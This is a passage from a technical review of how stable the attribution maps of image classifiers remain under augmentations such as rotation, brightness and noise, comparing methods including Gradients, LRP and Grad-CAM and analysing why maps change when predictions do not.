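| Deconvolution | 1.014 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.449 | 0.434 | 0.437 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.636 | 0.546 | 0.478 | 0.327 | 0.209 | 0.229 |
| Gradients | 0.442 | 0.354 | 0.468 | 0.246 | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| Input x Gradient | 0.443 | 0.343 | 0.330 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.120 |

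The standard errors are at most 0.007, so a different random sample of photographs would probably give nearly the same table. All six ratios above 1 are for colour augmentations, four of them for hue. Two of the six (1.005 and 1.006) are too close to 1 to count as a difference.

One of the lowest ratios, 0.127 for Gradients under rotation, means an average correlation of about 0.12, since the probability scores for these intervals should be around 0.95. The unrotated photograph raises even that average, because its map has a correlation of 1 with itself. If the Pomeranian is typical, tilting the photograph by a few degrees produces a Gradients map that has almost nothing in common, pixel by pixel, with the tilted original map, while the probability of "pomeranian" hardly changes.

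### Colour changes and geometric changes

Geometric augmentations disturbed the maps more than colour augmentations did. For seven of the eight methods, the lowest colour ratio is higher than the highest geometric ratio. The exception is EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat, whose ratio is 0.662 for brightness and at least 0.691 for each geometric change.

Interpolation could explain the difference, since rotation and scaling blend neighbouring pixels and colour changes don't. Stronger geometric changes are a less likely explanation, because the 10% rule matches the intervals by their effect on the network. Translation helps to separate the two explanations, because a shift by whole pixels needs no blending. Gradients maps were about twice as stable under translation (0.246) as under rotation (0.127) or scaling (0.122). The smoother maps of Guided Backpropagation gained much less, and those of EpsilonPlusFlat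 gained nothing. We would expect roughly this pattern if interpolation hurts noisy maps most.

Interpolation is only part of the explanation. Blending the old map lowers the correlation by only about 16%, even for a very noisy map, which is far too little to halve a ratio. The ratio of 0.246 is also still well below 0.354, the lowest colour ratio for Gradients.

Deconvolution behaves differently from the other methods. It matches Guided Backpropagation for colour changes, with ratios close to 1, but its ratios fall to about 0.44 for all three geometric changes. A possible reason is that its map for a given class looks much the same whatever the photograph shows. Deconvolution ignores which ReLUs were on, so the photograph can influence a ResNet50's map only through the single max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Brightening the photograph would barely change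 such a map, and the map would not rotate with the photograph. Comparing the Deconvolution maps of two different Pomeranians would be an easy way to check this.

### Differences between methods

Under rotation, the ratios range from 0.126 to 0.819 across attribution methods, so the choice of method matters more than the choice of augmentation. Tětková and Hansen write that they did not expect the methods to differ so much.

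Input x Gradient scores clearly lower than Gradients only for brightness (0.330 against 0.468). This is expected, because adding a constant to the input changes its product with the gradient even if the gradient stays the same. Integrated Gradients does better than Gradients in every column, but by only 0.01 for brightness, probably because its baseline doesn't brighten with the photograph, which cancels most of the benefit of averaging.

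The three forms of LRP differ from one another nearly as much as some unrelated methods do. Their names list the rules for the dense layers at the end of the network, the convolutional layers and the first layer. In the convolutional layers, EpsilonPlusFlat shares relevance only among inputs that contributed positively to a unit, while EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat gives positive contributions double weight and subtracts the negative ones. The two are otherwise identical, but the ratio for brightness is 0.923 for EpsilonPlusFlat and 0.662 for EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat.

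EpsilonGammaBox has the lowest ratio of the three composites in every column. It is also the only one without the "flat" rule, which divides a first-layer unit's relevance equally among its inputs and so smooths the map. The procedure favours smooth maps under rotation and scaling, so part of the advantage of the other two may come from smoothing alone.

A statement that "LRP is stable" therefore means little unless it names the rules. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026), a survey of work on brain scans, also concludes that the rules determine the quality of the explanations, and that researchers often give little justification for their choice. It describes two studies of Alzheimer's disease that got good results with the positive-only rule, which EpsilonPlusFlat uses in its convolutional layers. However, those studies judged how useful the maps were, not how stable.

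### Limits of the ImageNet study

Tětková and Hansen also tested two convolutional networks, the older VGG16 and the newer EfficientNetV2, but no transformers. They report "similar tendencies" for both but print no ratios, so we can't tell whether, for example, Deconvolution also falls by half on VGG16. That result would be useful because VGG16 has five max-pooling layers through which the photograph could influence the map.

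The standard errors cover variation between photographs, but not variation between training runs of the same network from different random starts. The closest thing to a repeat run is the second ResNet50, which was trained with a different recipe and had much the same ratios for brightness.

The study leaves out the popular methods Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad. It covers one dataset and only correct predictions, although a user might most want an explanation when the network is wrong. The geometric changes are small and applied one at a time, whereas two photographs of the same dog would usually differ in angle, distance and lighting at once.

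### Medical images under compression and noise

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues fill some of these gaps in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They tested ten attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and two of its descendants, on four convolutional networks and four transformers, using skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They reduced the contrast of each test image, compressed it as a JPEG, or added speckle noise, the grainy kind that sensors produce.

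They compared maps in three ways, two of which matter here. One is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from research on image quality and equals 1 for identical maps. The other is their own measure, $\rho$. To compute it, they smoothed both maps over windows of 3 by 3 pixels, rescaled each to add up to 1, and subtracted the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them from 1.

The contrast test is the closest to the ImageNet experiment, because it hardly affected the predictions. On the skin photographs, the accuracy of ResNet50 went from 0.91 to 0.90, while the maps changed by very different amounts:

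| Method (ResNet50, reduced contrast) | $\rho$ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| FinerCAM | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Gradients | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Input x Gradient | 0.71 | 0.33 |

By SSIM, the last three methods rank in the same order as they did for brightness on ImageNet. The Grad-CAM family, which Tětková and Hansen didn't test, is far more stable, probably in part because its maps are coarse and have little fine detail to change.

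Input x Gradient's last place is a little surprising, because in theory it is perfectly robust to a pure change of contrast. But software usually reduces contrast by pulling pixels towards an average grey rather than black, which also adds a constant to every pixel, as brightening does.

Even unrelated maps can have a high $\rho$. If their scores follow an exponential distribution, $\rho$ would be about 0.72 before the smoothing, which raises it further. A value of 0.71 could therefore mean that two maps have very little in common.

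The results for JPEG compression and speckle noise are harder to interpret because these distortions also made the predictions worse. ResNet50's accuracy fell to 0.77 and 0.73, and Grad-CAM's SSIM fell to 0.71 and 0.68. Repetto and colleagues applied the distortions to every test image, including those whose predicted class changed, so some of the change in the maps is what a faithful method should show. We can't calculate $S$ because they report accuracy instead of the probability for each image, and one result per distortion instead of a response curve.

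On ResNet50, SmoothGrad's SSIM was nearly the same for reduced contrast (0.62), compression (0.61) and speckle noise (0.61), even though compression and speckle noise did far more damage to the predictions. SmoothGrad's own randomness may explain this, since two runs on the same image give somewhat different maps unless the added noise is identical. If two runs on an unaltered image also had an SSIM of about 0.6, the distortions would have contributed almost nothing to the differences between maps. A study of any method with a random component needs to compare repeated runs on unaltered images as a control.

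The robustness of the attribution maps also depended on the network. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, kept its accuracy of 0.93 when the contrast fell, so its predictions were at least as stable as ResNet50's. But Grad-CAM's SSIM was only 0.60 on ConvNeXt, compared with 0.92 on ResNet50.

### Vision transformers

Repetto and colleagues used two methods specialised for transformers. AttnLRP extends LRP to attention layers, and LibraGrad corrects the gradients inside the transformer before passing them to Grad-CAM++. On a standard vision transformer (ViT), reducing the contrast lowered accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.92. LibraGrad was more stable by $\rho$ (0.88, against 0.80 for AttnLRP), but AttnLRP was more stable by SSIM (0.87, against 0.76 for LibraGrad). Both gaps widened under compression, where $\rho$ was 0.79 for LibraGrad and 0.59 for AttnLRP, and SSIM was 0.42 and 0.76.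 Tětková and Hansen's ranking might also change with a measure other than correlation.

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper, compared eleven methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, again using only correct predictions. Their networks were a ResNet-50, a ViT, and the image half of CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions. For stability they used sensitivity, the largest change in the map $g$ that they could produce by adding a small amount of noise $\varepsilon$ to the picture:

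$$\mathrm{SENS} = \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2\le r}\ \lVert g(f,x+\varepsilon)-g(f,x)\rVert$$

A low value is good. Three of the methods show how much the result depends on the network:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.467 | 0.494 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.152 | 0.204 |
| IDGI | 0.120 | 0.641 | 0.153 |

IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that tries to remove noise at each step, was about four times as sensitive on the ViT as on CLIP, even though the two networks have the same architecture. The difference must therefore come from what they learned. A stability ranking from one ResNet50 may not carry over to a transformer, or even from one transformer to another with the same layers.

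The sensitivity of zero for occlusion on ResNet-50 is hard to believe. Kowsar and colleagues attribute it to occlusion being deterministic, but determinism only guarantees the same map for the same picture, and the test changes the picture. Occlusion was just as deterministic on the ViT, where its sensitivity was 0.467. The noise may have been too weak to register on ResNet-50, or there may be an error. Until someone explains the zero, it is poor evidence that occlusion is stable.

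Kowsar and colleagues also rank the methods overall, with SmoothGrad first on ResNet-50 and near the bottom on the ViT. Those ranks average six measures, of which only sensitivity concerns stability, so they are weak evidence of how robust the maps are relative to the classifier.

Neither study rotated its images, but Jiao and colleagues tested a transformer under geometric changes, using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Before they retrained it, a ViT-B/16 had an attribution stability of only 0.14. Their score is not $S$, so we can't compare it directly with the 0.12 to 0.88 that Tětková and Hansen found for geometric changes, but the low score does suggest that transformers have the same problem.

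### Molecules written in different ways

Chemists often write a molecule as a string of characters, and the same molecule usually has many valid strings, depending on which atom comes first. Rewriting the string is a clean augmentation because it needs no interpolation, pushes nothing out of the frame, and leaves the molecule, and therefore the correct answer, unchanged. The attribution scores are expected to be equivariant, in the sense that each atom keeps its score wherever it appears in the new string.

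*Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI* (2024) applies this idea to several models and attribution methods, and its subtitle reports "inconsistencies between method, model and human intuition". The setting is too different from photographs to support any particular number in the ImageNet table, but it has no pixels, so resampling can't have caused the inconsistent explanations.

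### Are LRP and Guided Backpropagation unusually sensitive to noise?

*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 124 medical imaging studies, seems to contradict the ImageNet results. It reports that LRP and Guided Backpropagation, the two most stable families in Tětková and Hansen's table, "showed highest vulnerability to noise", with maps changing by more than 40% under minor perturbations.

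The review cites no study for this claim. It says that only 10 of the 124 studies formally evaluated their explanations, and its table of those ten lists no noise test of either method. For LRP, the table notes only that quantitative evaluation is possible. Elsewhere, the review says that none of the studies used formal evaluation metrics for explainability.

The closest candidate is a passage about Alzheimer's disease in which Fayaz and colleagues write that Guided Backpropagation, occlusion, Input x Gradient and LRP did badly in some robustness experiments. The description fits a study by Eitel and colleagues that compared these methods on brain scans, but it conflicts with accounts of that study's results. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, report that LRP performed best overall and that the average maps of LRP,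 Guided Backpropagation and Input x Gradient varied about a tenth as much as those of occlusion. *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* reports that LRP and Guided Backpropagation were the most consistent.

Eitel and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data and compared their attribution maps, which tests stability under retraining. They didn't add noise to the scans, so a method could do well on this test and still produce maps that change a lot when the image is noisy.

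The figure of 40% may not conflict with the ImageNet results even if it is correct. The review recommends measuring robustness by the L2 distance between maps. Suppose noise adds an unrelated pattern to a map, and the pattern's length is 40% of the map's own. If both have a mean of zero, the correlation between the old map and the new one is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.4^2}} \approx 0.93$$

A map can therefore "change by 40%" and still have a correlation that would count as very stable in Tětková and Hansen's table. This could reconcile the size of the change with their results, but not the claim that these two methods are the most vulnerable.

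There is a little direct evidence. Under speckle noise, Repetto and colleagues found that AttnLRP, a form of LRP, had a lower $\rho$ than LibraGrad on all four transformers but a higher SSIM on two of them. Which method is more sensitive therefore depends on the measure and the network. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024) describes a fetal ultrasound study in which Guided Backpropagation maps stayed consistent although the heart varied in size, position and contrast. This agrees with the ImageNet results, but the study compared different heart images rather than altered copies of one image.

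We can't resolve the conflict without knowing the source of the review's claim. For now, the claim is weak evidence against 48 published ratios with small standard errors. But Tětková and Hansen didn't test noise, so their table doesn't refute it. Adding noise to the same 391 photographs as a seventh augmentation, and reporting both correlation and L2 distance, would resolve the conflict for ResNet50.

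## Why can a map change when the prediction does not?

In Tětková and Hansen's study, rotating photographs by up to 18 degrees barely lowered the class probability but left the Gradients maps with almost no resemblance to the originals. This is partly because the probability depends on a function's value and the gradient on its slope, and a function can have nearly the same value at two nearby points but very different slopes.

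### Small ripples, large slopes

Take any smooth function $f$ and add a tiny, fast ripple:

$$g(x) = f(x) + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad g'(x) = f'(x) + 10\cos(1000x)$$

The ripple moves the output by at most 0.01, but it moves the slope by up to 10.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and the score is $3x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(1000x_1)$. The derivative for pixel 2 is always 1. The derivative for pixel 1 is 13 at $x_1 = 0$ but zero at $x_1 \approx 0.0019$, which is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. The score changes by only 0.015 between these two values, but in the map pixel 1 goes from being by far the more important pixel to being irrelevant.

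The gradient is correct at both points, but it describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, and someone who asks which pixels mattered is usually asking about a larger change. Lowering pixel 1 from 1 to 0 reduces the score by 3.008, so the ripple would barely affect an occlusion map.

Integrated Gradients also gives 3.008 for that change, because the ripple's slopes cancel on the path from black to the image. They don't cancel for every ripple. If the ripple is $0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$ and both pixels are at 0.5, the two pixels are equal along the whole path, so the ripple's slope stays at 10 and adds 5 to pixel 1's attribution. Raising pixel 1 by 0.00314 removes the added 5 but leaves the ripple's value at zero. This may be part of why Integrated Gradients was only modestly more stable than Gradients under rotation (0.209 against 0.127).

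Differentiating $\sin(\omega x)$ multiplies its amplitude by $\omega$, so the gradient amplifies fast oscillations more than slow ones. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking the gradient acts as a high-pass filter, which amplifies fast variation, while perturbing the input acts as a low-pass filter, which suppresses it.

Some evidence suggests that real gradients contain a lot of detail that matters little to the output. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) used the gradients of ImageNet classifiers to predict how the output would respond to a slight change in the image, then repeated the prediction after removing the fine pixel-to-pixel detail from the gradients. The error stayed close to that of the full gradients, whereas shuffled gradients and random noise gave larger errors. This fine detail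 is variation across the map, which isn't quite the same as a ripple in the function, but both can change a map a great deal with little effect on the prediction.

### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the same problem geometrically. All the images with a given output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface at every point. If the gradient turns as we move along the surface, the surface must be curved. On a circle of radius $r$, moving a distance $d$ turns the perpendicular by $d/r$ radians. If the radius is 0.01, moving 0.016 is enough to turn it by 90 degrees.

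For a network with smooth units, they prove that the gradient map $h$, scaled to length 1, obeys

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby images with the same output, $d_g$ is the distance between them along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature. $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharply each unit bends. As $\beta$ grows, the units approach ReLUs and the bound grows without limit. The surface of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the edges.

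The distance between two images along a curved surface can also be much longer than the straight line between them, so two images that look almost identical may be far apart by the distance used in the bound.

This account fits the attacks it was designed to explain better than it fits everyday changes. The bound is an upper limit, so high curvature allows the map to change but doesn't force it to. The bound is also uninformative once curvature times distance exceeds 2, because two maps of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart. A 10-degree rotation changes nearly every pixel and almost certainly exceeds that threshold.

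### Networks that are invariant, or nearly so

If a change to the input leaves a network's output exactly the same for every image, the network's gradients are equivariant under the conditions on the change given earlier. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on networks built to be exactly invariant, including convolutional networks for heartbeat recordings and clothing pictures, a graph network for molecules, and a network that reads 3D objects as unordered sets of 1,000 points. They used between 433 and 1,000 test examples per dataset. Methods with an all-zero baseline behaved as the theory predicts, but Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, which use random baselines, did not.

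They then relaxed the assumption in two ways. The first used WideResNets with filters repeated in rotated and mirrored versions, trained on CIFAR100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and STL10 (somewhat larger ones in 10 classes). This design pushes a network strongly towards invariance under rotations and reflections, but training can still break that invariance. During training, the predictions stayed almost invariant while the equivariance of the gradients collapsed. Interpolation can't have caused the collapse, because the tests used only quarter turns and reflections, which need no interpolation.

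The invariant convolutional networks average each feature over all positions before the final layers, which discards information about where the feature was. In the second experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced this averaging with a "flatten" step, which gives every position its own weights. They trained one flattened network normally (the Standard-CNN) and one on randomly shifted copies of the data (the Augmented-CNN). The Augmented-CNN became almost invariant, but its attribution maps were still far from equivariant.

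Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that we should not assume a linear relation between a model's invariance and that of its explanations. Even a slight loss of invariance in the model can make the maps fragile, though it doesn't always.

"Almost invariant" is a fairly generous description. They measured it by the cosine similarity between the two lists of class probabilities, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in a two-class problem still gives a similarity of 0.99. The networks may therefore have lost about as much probability as Tětková and Hansen's did, which would make the result less surprising but more relevant to ordinary classifiers. In the heartbeat comparison, flattening may not be the only cause, because the flattened networks also have three max-pooling layers that the invariant one lacks.

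The ripple explains why near-invariance offers so little protection. Write the small error in the network's invariance as $r(x)$, so that $f(Tx) = f(x) + r(x)$. If $T$ only rearranges pixels, differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla f(Tx) = T\,\nabla f(x) + T\,\nabla r(x)$$

The first term on the right is the map we want. The second depends on the slope of the error $r$, which can be large even when $r$ is tiny. Training the network to give the right answer on shifted pictures keeps $r$ small at those pictures but does not directly keep its slope small.

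### What happens inside the network

The invariant network for clothing pictures had filters that moved one pixel at a time, padding that wrapped around from one edge to the other, and averaging over all positions at the end. A typical ImageNet classifier has only the averaging, and several of its other parts can change the map while the output stays about the same.

Each ReLU is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, the network is a linear function of the image plus a constant, so its gradient is constant. When a unit switches, the output changes continuously because the unit's value is near zero. The gradient jumps, because a unit that is barely on passes back as much gradient as one that is strongly on. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) gives a small example with a unit exactly at its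 threshold. The output is 6 whether the unit is counted as on or off, but the derivative for one of the inputs is 0 if it is on and −1 if it is off.

Rotation probably switches many units on or off at once. A filter that responds to vertical edges responds less when the edge tilts, and another filter responds more. The network may reach the same probability from the same part of the dog, but through different units with different slopes.

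Strided layers can stop an attribution map from moving with the image, even when the score hardly changes. A layer with a stride of 2 applies its filter at every second position. Suppose the filter is three pixels wide with equal weights, and the score is the sum of the layer's outputs. Neighbouring filter positions overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel counts twice, and the gradient map along a row is 1, 2, 1, 2. If we shift a smooth image by one pixel, the score hardly changes, and the map stays the same because the filter positions are fixed. The map should have moved with the image to become 2, 1, 2, 1, which has a correlation of −1 with the actual map.

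A ResNet50 reduces a photograph 224 pixels wide, in stages, to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 pixels of the photograph's width. Only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels move the image by a whole number of cells at every stage. Tětková and Hansen's largest shift was about 13 pixels, so none of their shifts met this condition.

**Max-pooling.** The gradient flows back only to the largest value in each window. Take a row of four pixels on a black background, with values 3, 5, 4 and 1, and windows two pixels wide:

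| | Windows | Sum of the largest values | Gradient for the four pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 5), (4, 1) | 9 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Shifted by one pixel | (0, 3), (5, 4), (1, 0) | 9 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |

The score is the same, but the two maps have a correlation of −0.58 after we line them up. This is consistent with the equivariance theorem, which applies only if the scores are also equal for nearby images. If we raise the first pixel from 3 to 4, the original row still scores 9 but the shifted one scores 10.

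Muzellec and colleagues found that in a version of ResNet50 with max-pooling between its blocks, the fine detail in the gradient increased sharply at each pooling step and formed a checkerboard pattern. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training. When they used average pooling instead, which spreads the gradient evenly over each window, the excess detail largely disappeared. VGG16 behaved similarly. The ordinary ResNet50 has only one max-pooling layer, so strides probably matter more there.

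Near the edge of a picture, filters need values from outside the frame, and networks usually supply zeros, called padding. Filters there respond to this artificial border as well as to the picture. Deeper units take in a larger area of the picture, so the effect reaches further inwards with every layer. If a dog in the picture moves towards the edge, units that previously received only dog and grass now receive padding too. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial, warns that border padding can make maps unreliable when a network trained on small pictures processes a large one directly.

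A vision transformer divides an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and applies the same learned weights to each patch. The derivative for a pixel therefore depends on its place within its patch. When a dog in the image moves by 5 pixels, the pixels of its nose are multiplied by different weights, and some of them may end up in the next patch. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which develops a game-theoretic attribution method, notes that this division into patches breaks equivariance to translation. A shift by exactly 16 pixels keeps the patches intact, but the position codes that a standard vision transformer adds to them do not move with the image. The patch grid helps explain the stationary patterns that *DAVE* describes.

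### Why LRP and positive-only rules are more stable

For the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with non-negative inputs, the gradient is (1, 0) when the first input is larger and (0, 1) when the second is. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* builds this function from four ReLUs. Three of them compute $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$, with negative results replaced by zero, and the fourth halves the sum of their outputs. In this small network, gradient-based maps jump where the inputs are equal, while LRP changes smoothly. The version of LRP that uses only positive contributions, known as the $z^+$ rule, divides the relevance $R_v$ of each unit $v$ among the units $u$ that feed it:

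$$R_u = \sum_v \frac{x_u w_{uv}^+}{\sum_{u'} x_{u'} w_{u'v}^+}\, R_v$$

where $x_u$ is the value of unit $u$ and $w_{uv}^+$ is the weight from $u$ to $v$, with negative weights set to zero.

At the point (5, 4.99) the output is 5. The unit for $x_1 - x_2$ has a value of only 0.01, so it receives 0.005 of the relevance and passes it all to $x_1$. The unit for $x_1 + x_2$ receives the remaining 4.995 and divides it almost evenly. If we swap the two inputs, the output stays at 5 and the maps change as follows:

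| Method | Map at (5, 4.99) | Map at (4.99, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Input x Gradient | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| LRP, function built from ReLUs | (2.505, 2.495) | (2.495, 2.505) |
| LRP, function built as max-pooling | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |

LRP is stable in the third row because a unit's share of the relevance depends on its value, so a unit about to switch off has almost no relevance to lose. This protection is limited in the fourth row because a max-pooling unit normally passes all of its relevance to the winner. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that in networks of ReLUs and max-pooling, the most basic form of LRP is identical to Input x Gradient and can jump when a ReLU switches, while the $z^+$ rule stays continuous there. They also prove that every rule they study may jump when the winner of a max-pooling window changes.

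For VGG-16, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the image changed the basic rule's map by 1.5% and the other rules' maps by 0.06% to 0.11%. None of these changes would be visible, but the basic rule was at least 13 times as sensitive as the others.

The tutorial includes a test closer to an augmentation, which moves a handwritten 2 from left to right across the input of a convolutional network and tracks how much relevance falls in each quarter of the picture. The network's output varies relatively little, but the gradient-based maps vary strongly, and only the LRP maps change reasonably smoothly. Adding up the scores within each quarter removes most pixel-level noise, so interpolation or one-pixel displacements can't easily explain the jumps.

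Positive-only rules also have the advantage of avoiding cancellation. The gradient at a pixel adds up the effects of a huge number of paths through the network, some positive and some negative. Suppose the positive paths add up to 100 and the negative ones to −99, so the gradient is 1. If some units switch off and the positive total drops by 1%, the gradient falls from 1 to 0, while a sum of only the positive paths falls from 100 to 99.

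Tětková and Hansen's brightness results fit this explanation. The ratio was 0.923 for the positive-only EpsilonPlusFlat but 0.662 for EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat, which subtracts negative contributions. It was 0.632 for EpsilonGammaBox, which keeps negative weights and increases positive ones by only 25%, though this method also treats the first layer differently.

Guided Backpropagation benefits somewhat from the same effect. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) shows that Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule can both be written as ordinary backpropagation with a filter that removes negative terms. Guided Backpropagation still changes abruptly when a ReLU switches on or off, so more of its stability must come from the filter.

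The stability has a cost, however. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that when the $z^+$ rule passes through many layers, the combined effect approaches a matrix of rank 1, which produces the same pattern whatever goes in. For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to one unit below and 40% to the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

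If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the split after five layers is 0.50016 to 0.49984, and if it all starts on the second, the split is reversed. The map then contains almost no information about where the relevance started, and so almost none about which class we chose to explain. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each unit connects to only a small area, but the influence of the later layers still shrinks. Positive-only maps may be stable partly because they depend less on the part of the network that makes the final decision.

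### LRP on a vision transformer

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extended LRP to transformers that process an image in stages. They prove a conditional equivariance theorem for their method. Let $\pi$ be a rearrangement of the pixels, such as a shift that wraps around, and let $F_\ell(x)$ be the network's internal representation at layer $\ell$. If

$$F_\ell(\pi x) = \Pi_\ell F_\ell(x) \ \text{ at every layer, and } \ f_c(\pi x) = f_c(x),$$

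then $R(\pi x) = \pi R(x)$. Here $\Pi_\ell$ is the matching rearrangement at layer $\ell$, $f_c$ is the class score and $R$ is the attribution map. The theorem for gradients makes no assumption about inner layers. LRP needs one because its shares depend on the values inside the network, as the two ways of building $\max(x_1, x_2)$ illustrate.

Ordinary networks don't meet this condition exactly. For example, Swin-T, a popular transformer, computes attention within windows of 7 by 7 patches, and its first patches are 4 pixels wide. A shift of one window is therefore 7 patches, or 28 pixels. The next stage merges patches in 2 by 2 blocks, so the same shift becomes 3.5 merged patches and the image no longer lines up with the new grid.

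Nishankar and colleagues shifted images by whole windows on a trained Swin-T. The network's computation departed from exact equivariance by 0.07. The HiLRP maps kept a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. The HiLRP maps became less consistent as the network's departure from equivariance grew, which Nishankar and colleagues take as a sign that the maps reflect the model and not merely the image.

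Both methods explained the same network under the same shifts, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the images were shifted by whole windows, which keeps the first patch grid aligned and needs no interpolation. Shifting by 5 pixels would be a harder test. HiLRP also gives positive weights 25% extra, which smooths its maps. Repeating the test without this extra weight would indicate how much of the gap between the methods comes from smoothing.

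### Different evidence or a different description?

When the Pomeranian's map moves from its face to the ball after a rotation, either the network is using different evidence or the attribution method represents the same evidence differently. What to do next depends on which has happened. Jiao and colleagues point out that methods that leave the network unchanged can reveal or reduce inconsistency in the maps, but can't correct a network whose use of evidence changes with the angle.

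The covering test suggested earlier is more informative if we cover the face and the ball in turn, in both photographs. Suppose the probability of "pomeranian" behaves in one of these two ways:

| | Upright | Rotated, different evidence | Rotated, same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Face covered | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Ball covered | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

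A map that moves to the ball is correct in the middle column but misleading in the last one. The rippled function matches the last column because its gradient changes completely, while removing a pixel has nearly the same effect as before. An exactly invariant network cannot produce the results in the middle column as long as the cover moves with the image, because it gives the covered photograph the same probability before and after the change.

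Both may well happen at once in ordinary networks. Comparing methods on the same photographs gives a rough idea of the proportions, since every method explains the same network and therefore the same change in evidence. Under rotation, the ratio was 0.127 for Gradients and 0.796 for EpsilonPlusFlat. If the EpsilonPlusFlat map responds properly to changes in evidence, those changes can explain only a small part of the change in the Gradients map. The rank-1 result is a reason to doubt that premise, which would be worth checking by covering the same parts of a few dozen of the 391 photographs before and after rotation.

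## What do low and high ratios indicate?

Tětková and Hansen conclude from their low ratios that we can't rely on explanations for important tasks until they become more stable. That follows only if the maps should have stayed the same and the measurement is sound. A high ratio doesn't show that the explanations can be trusted, because a map can be very stable without depending on the network's decision.

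### Reading the number

On the main network, the probability's score should be around 0.95, so an $S$ of 0.5 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.48 between the maps, and an $S$ of 1 to about 0.95.

When $S$ is well below 1, small everyday changes to a photograph produce maps that differ from the original map in much of their detail. The ratio doesn't indicate which map is right. Both could be wrong, or both could be right if the network used different evidence for each image.

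When $S$ is near 1, the map's pattern was about as stable under augmentation as the classifier's probability. A user can expect similar maps from similar photographs, at least for the tested augmentations and strengths. $S$ does not measure whether those maps mark the right pixels.

An $S$ slightly above 1 is harder to interpret. Suppose a change of hue lowers the probability of "pomeranian" from 0.90 to 0.80 but leaves the map unchanged. The network may still be relying on the dog's face with less confidence, in which case the map is correct, since an overall drop in the scores does not affect the correlation. But a map unrelated to the network would give the same ratio. $S$ can also be at most about 1.05 here, so there is little reason to prefer a method with a ratio of 1.05 to one with a ratio of 1.00.

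### Possible causes of a low ratio

A low ratio has at least four possible causes, and each has a test that helps to separate it from the others.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | Rotate the original map with and without blending, and compare the two versions | The similarity is already low, although both versions come from the same map |
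| Unsuitable expectation | Move the baseline with the image, or compare classes | The ratio recovers, or it is low only for classes that depend on colour or orientation |
| Change of evidence | Cover the same parts of the object before and after the augmentation | The effect of covering each part changes along with the map |
| Noisy method | Average the maps of many slightly noisy copies of each photograph | The averaged maps agree much better, and covering each part has the same effect as before |

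It is best to check the measurement first with the resampling test, because this test doesn't need the network and its result affects how we interpret the other tests. For example, averaging also smooths the maps, which reduces the loss from interpolation. Without the resampling test, we might mistake a fault in the comparison for a fault in the attribution method.

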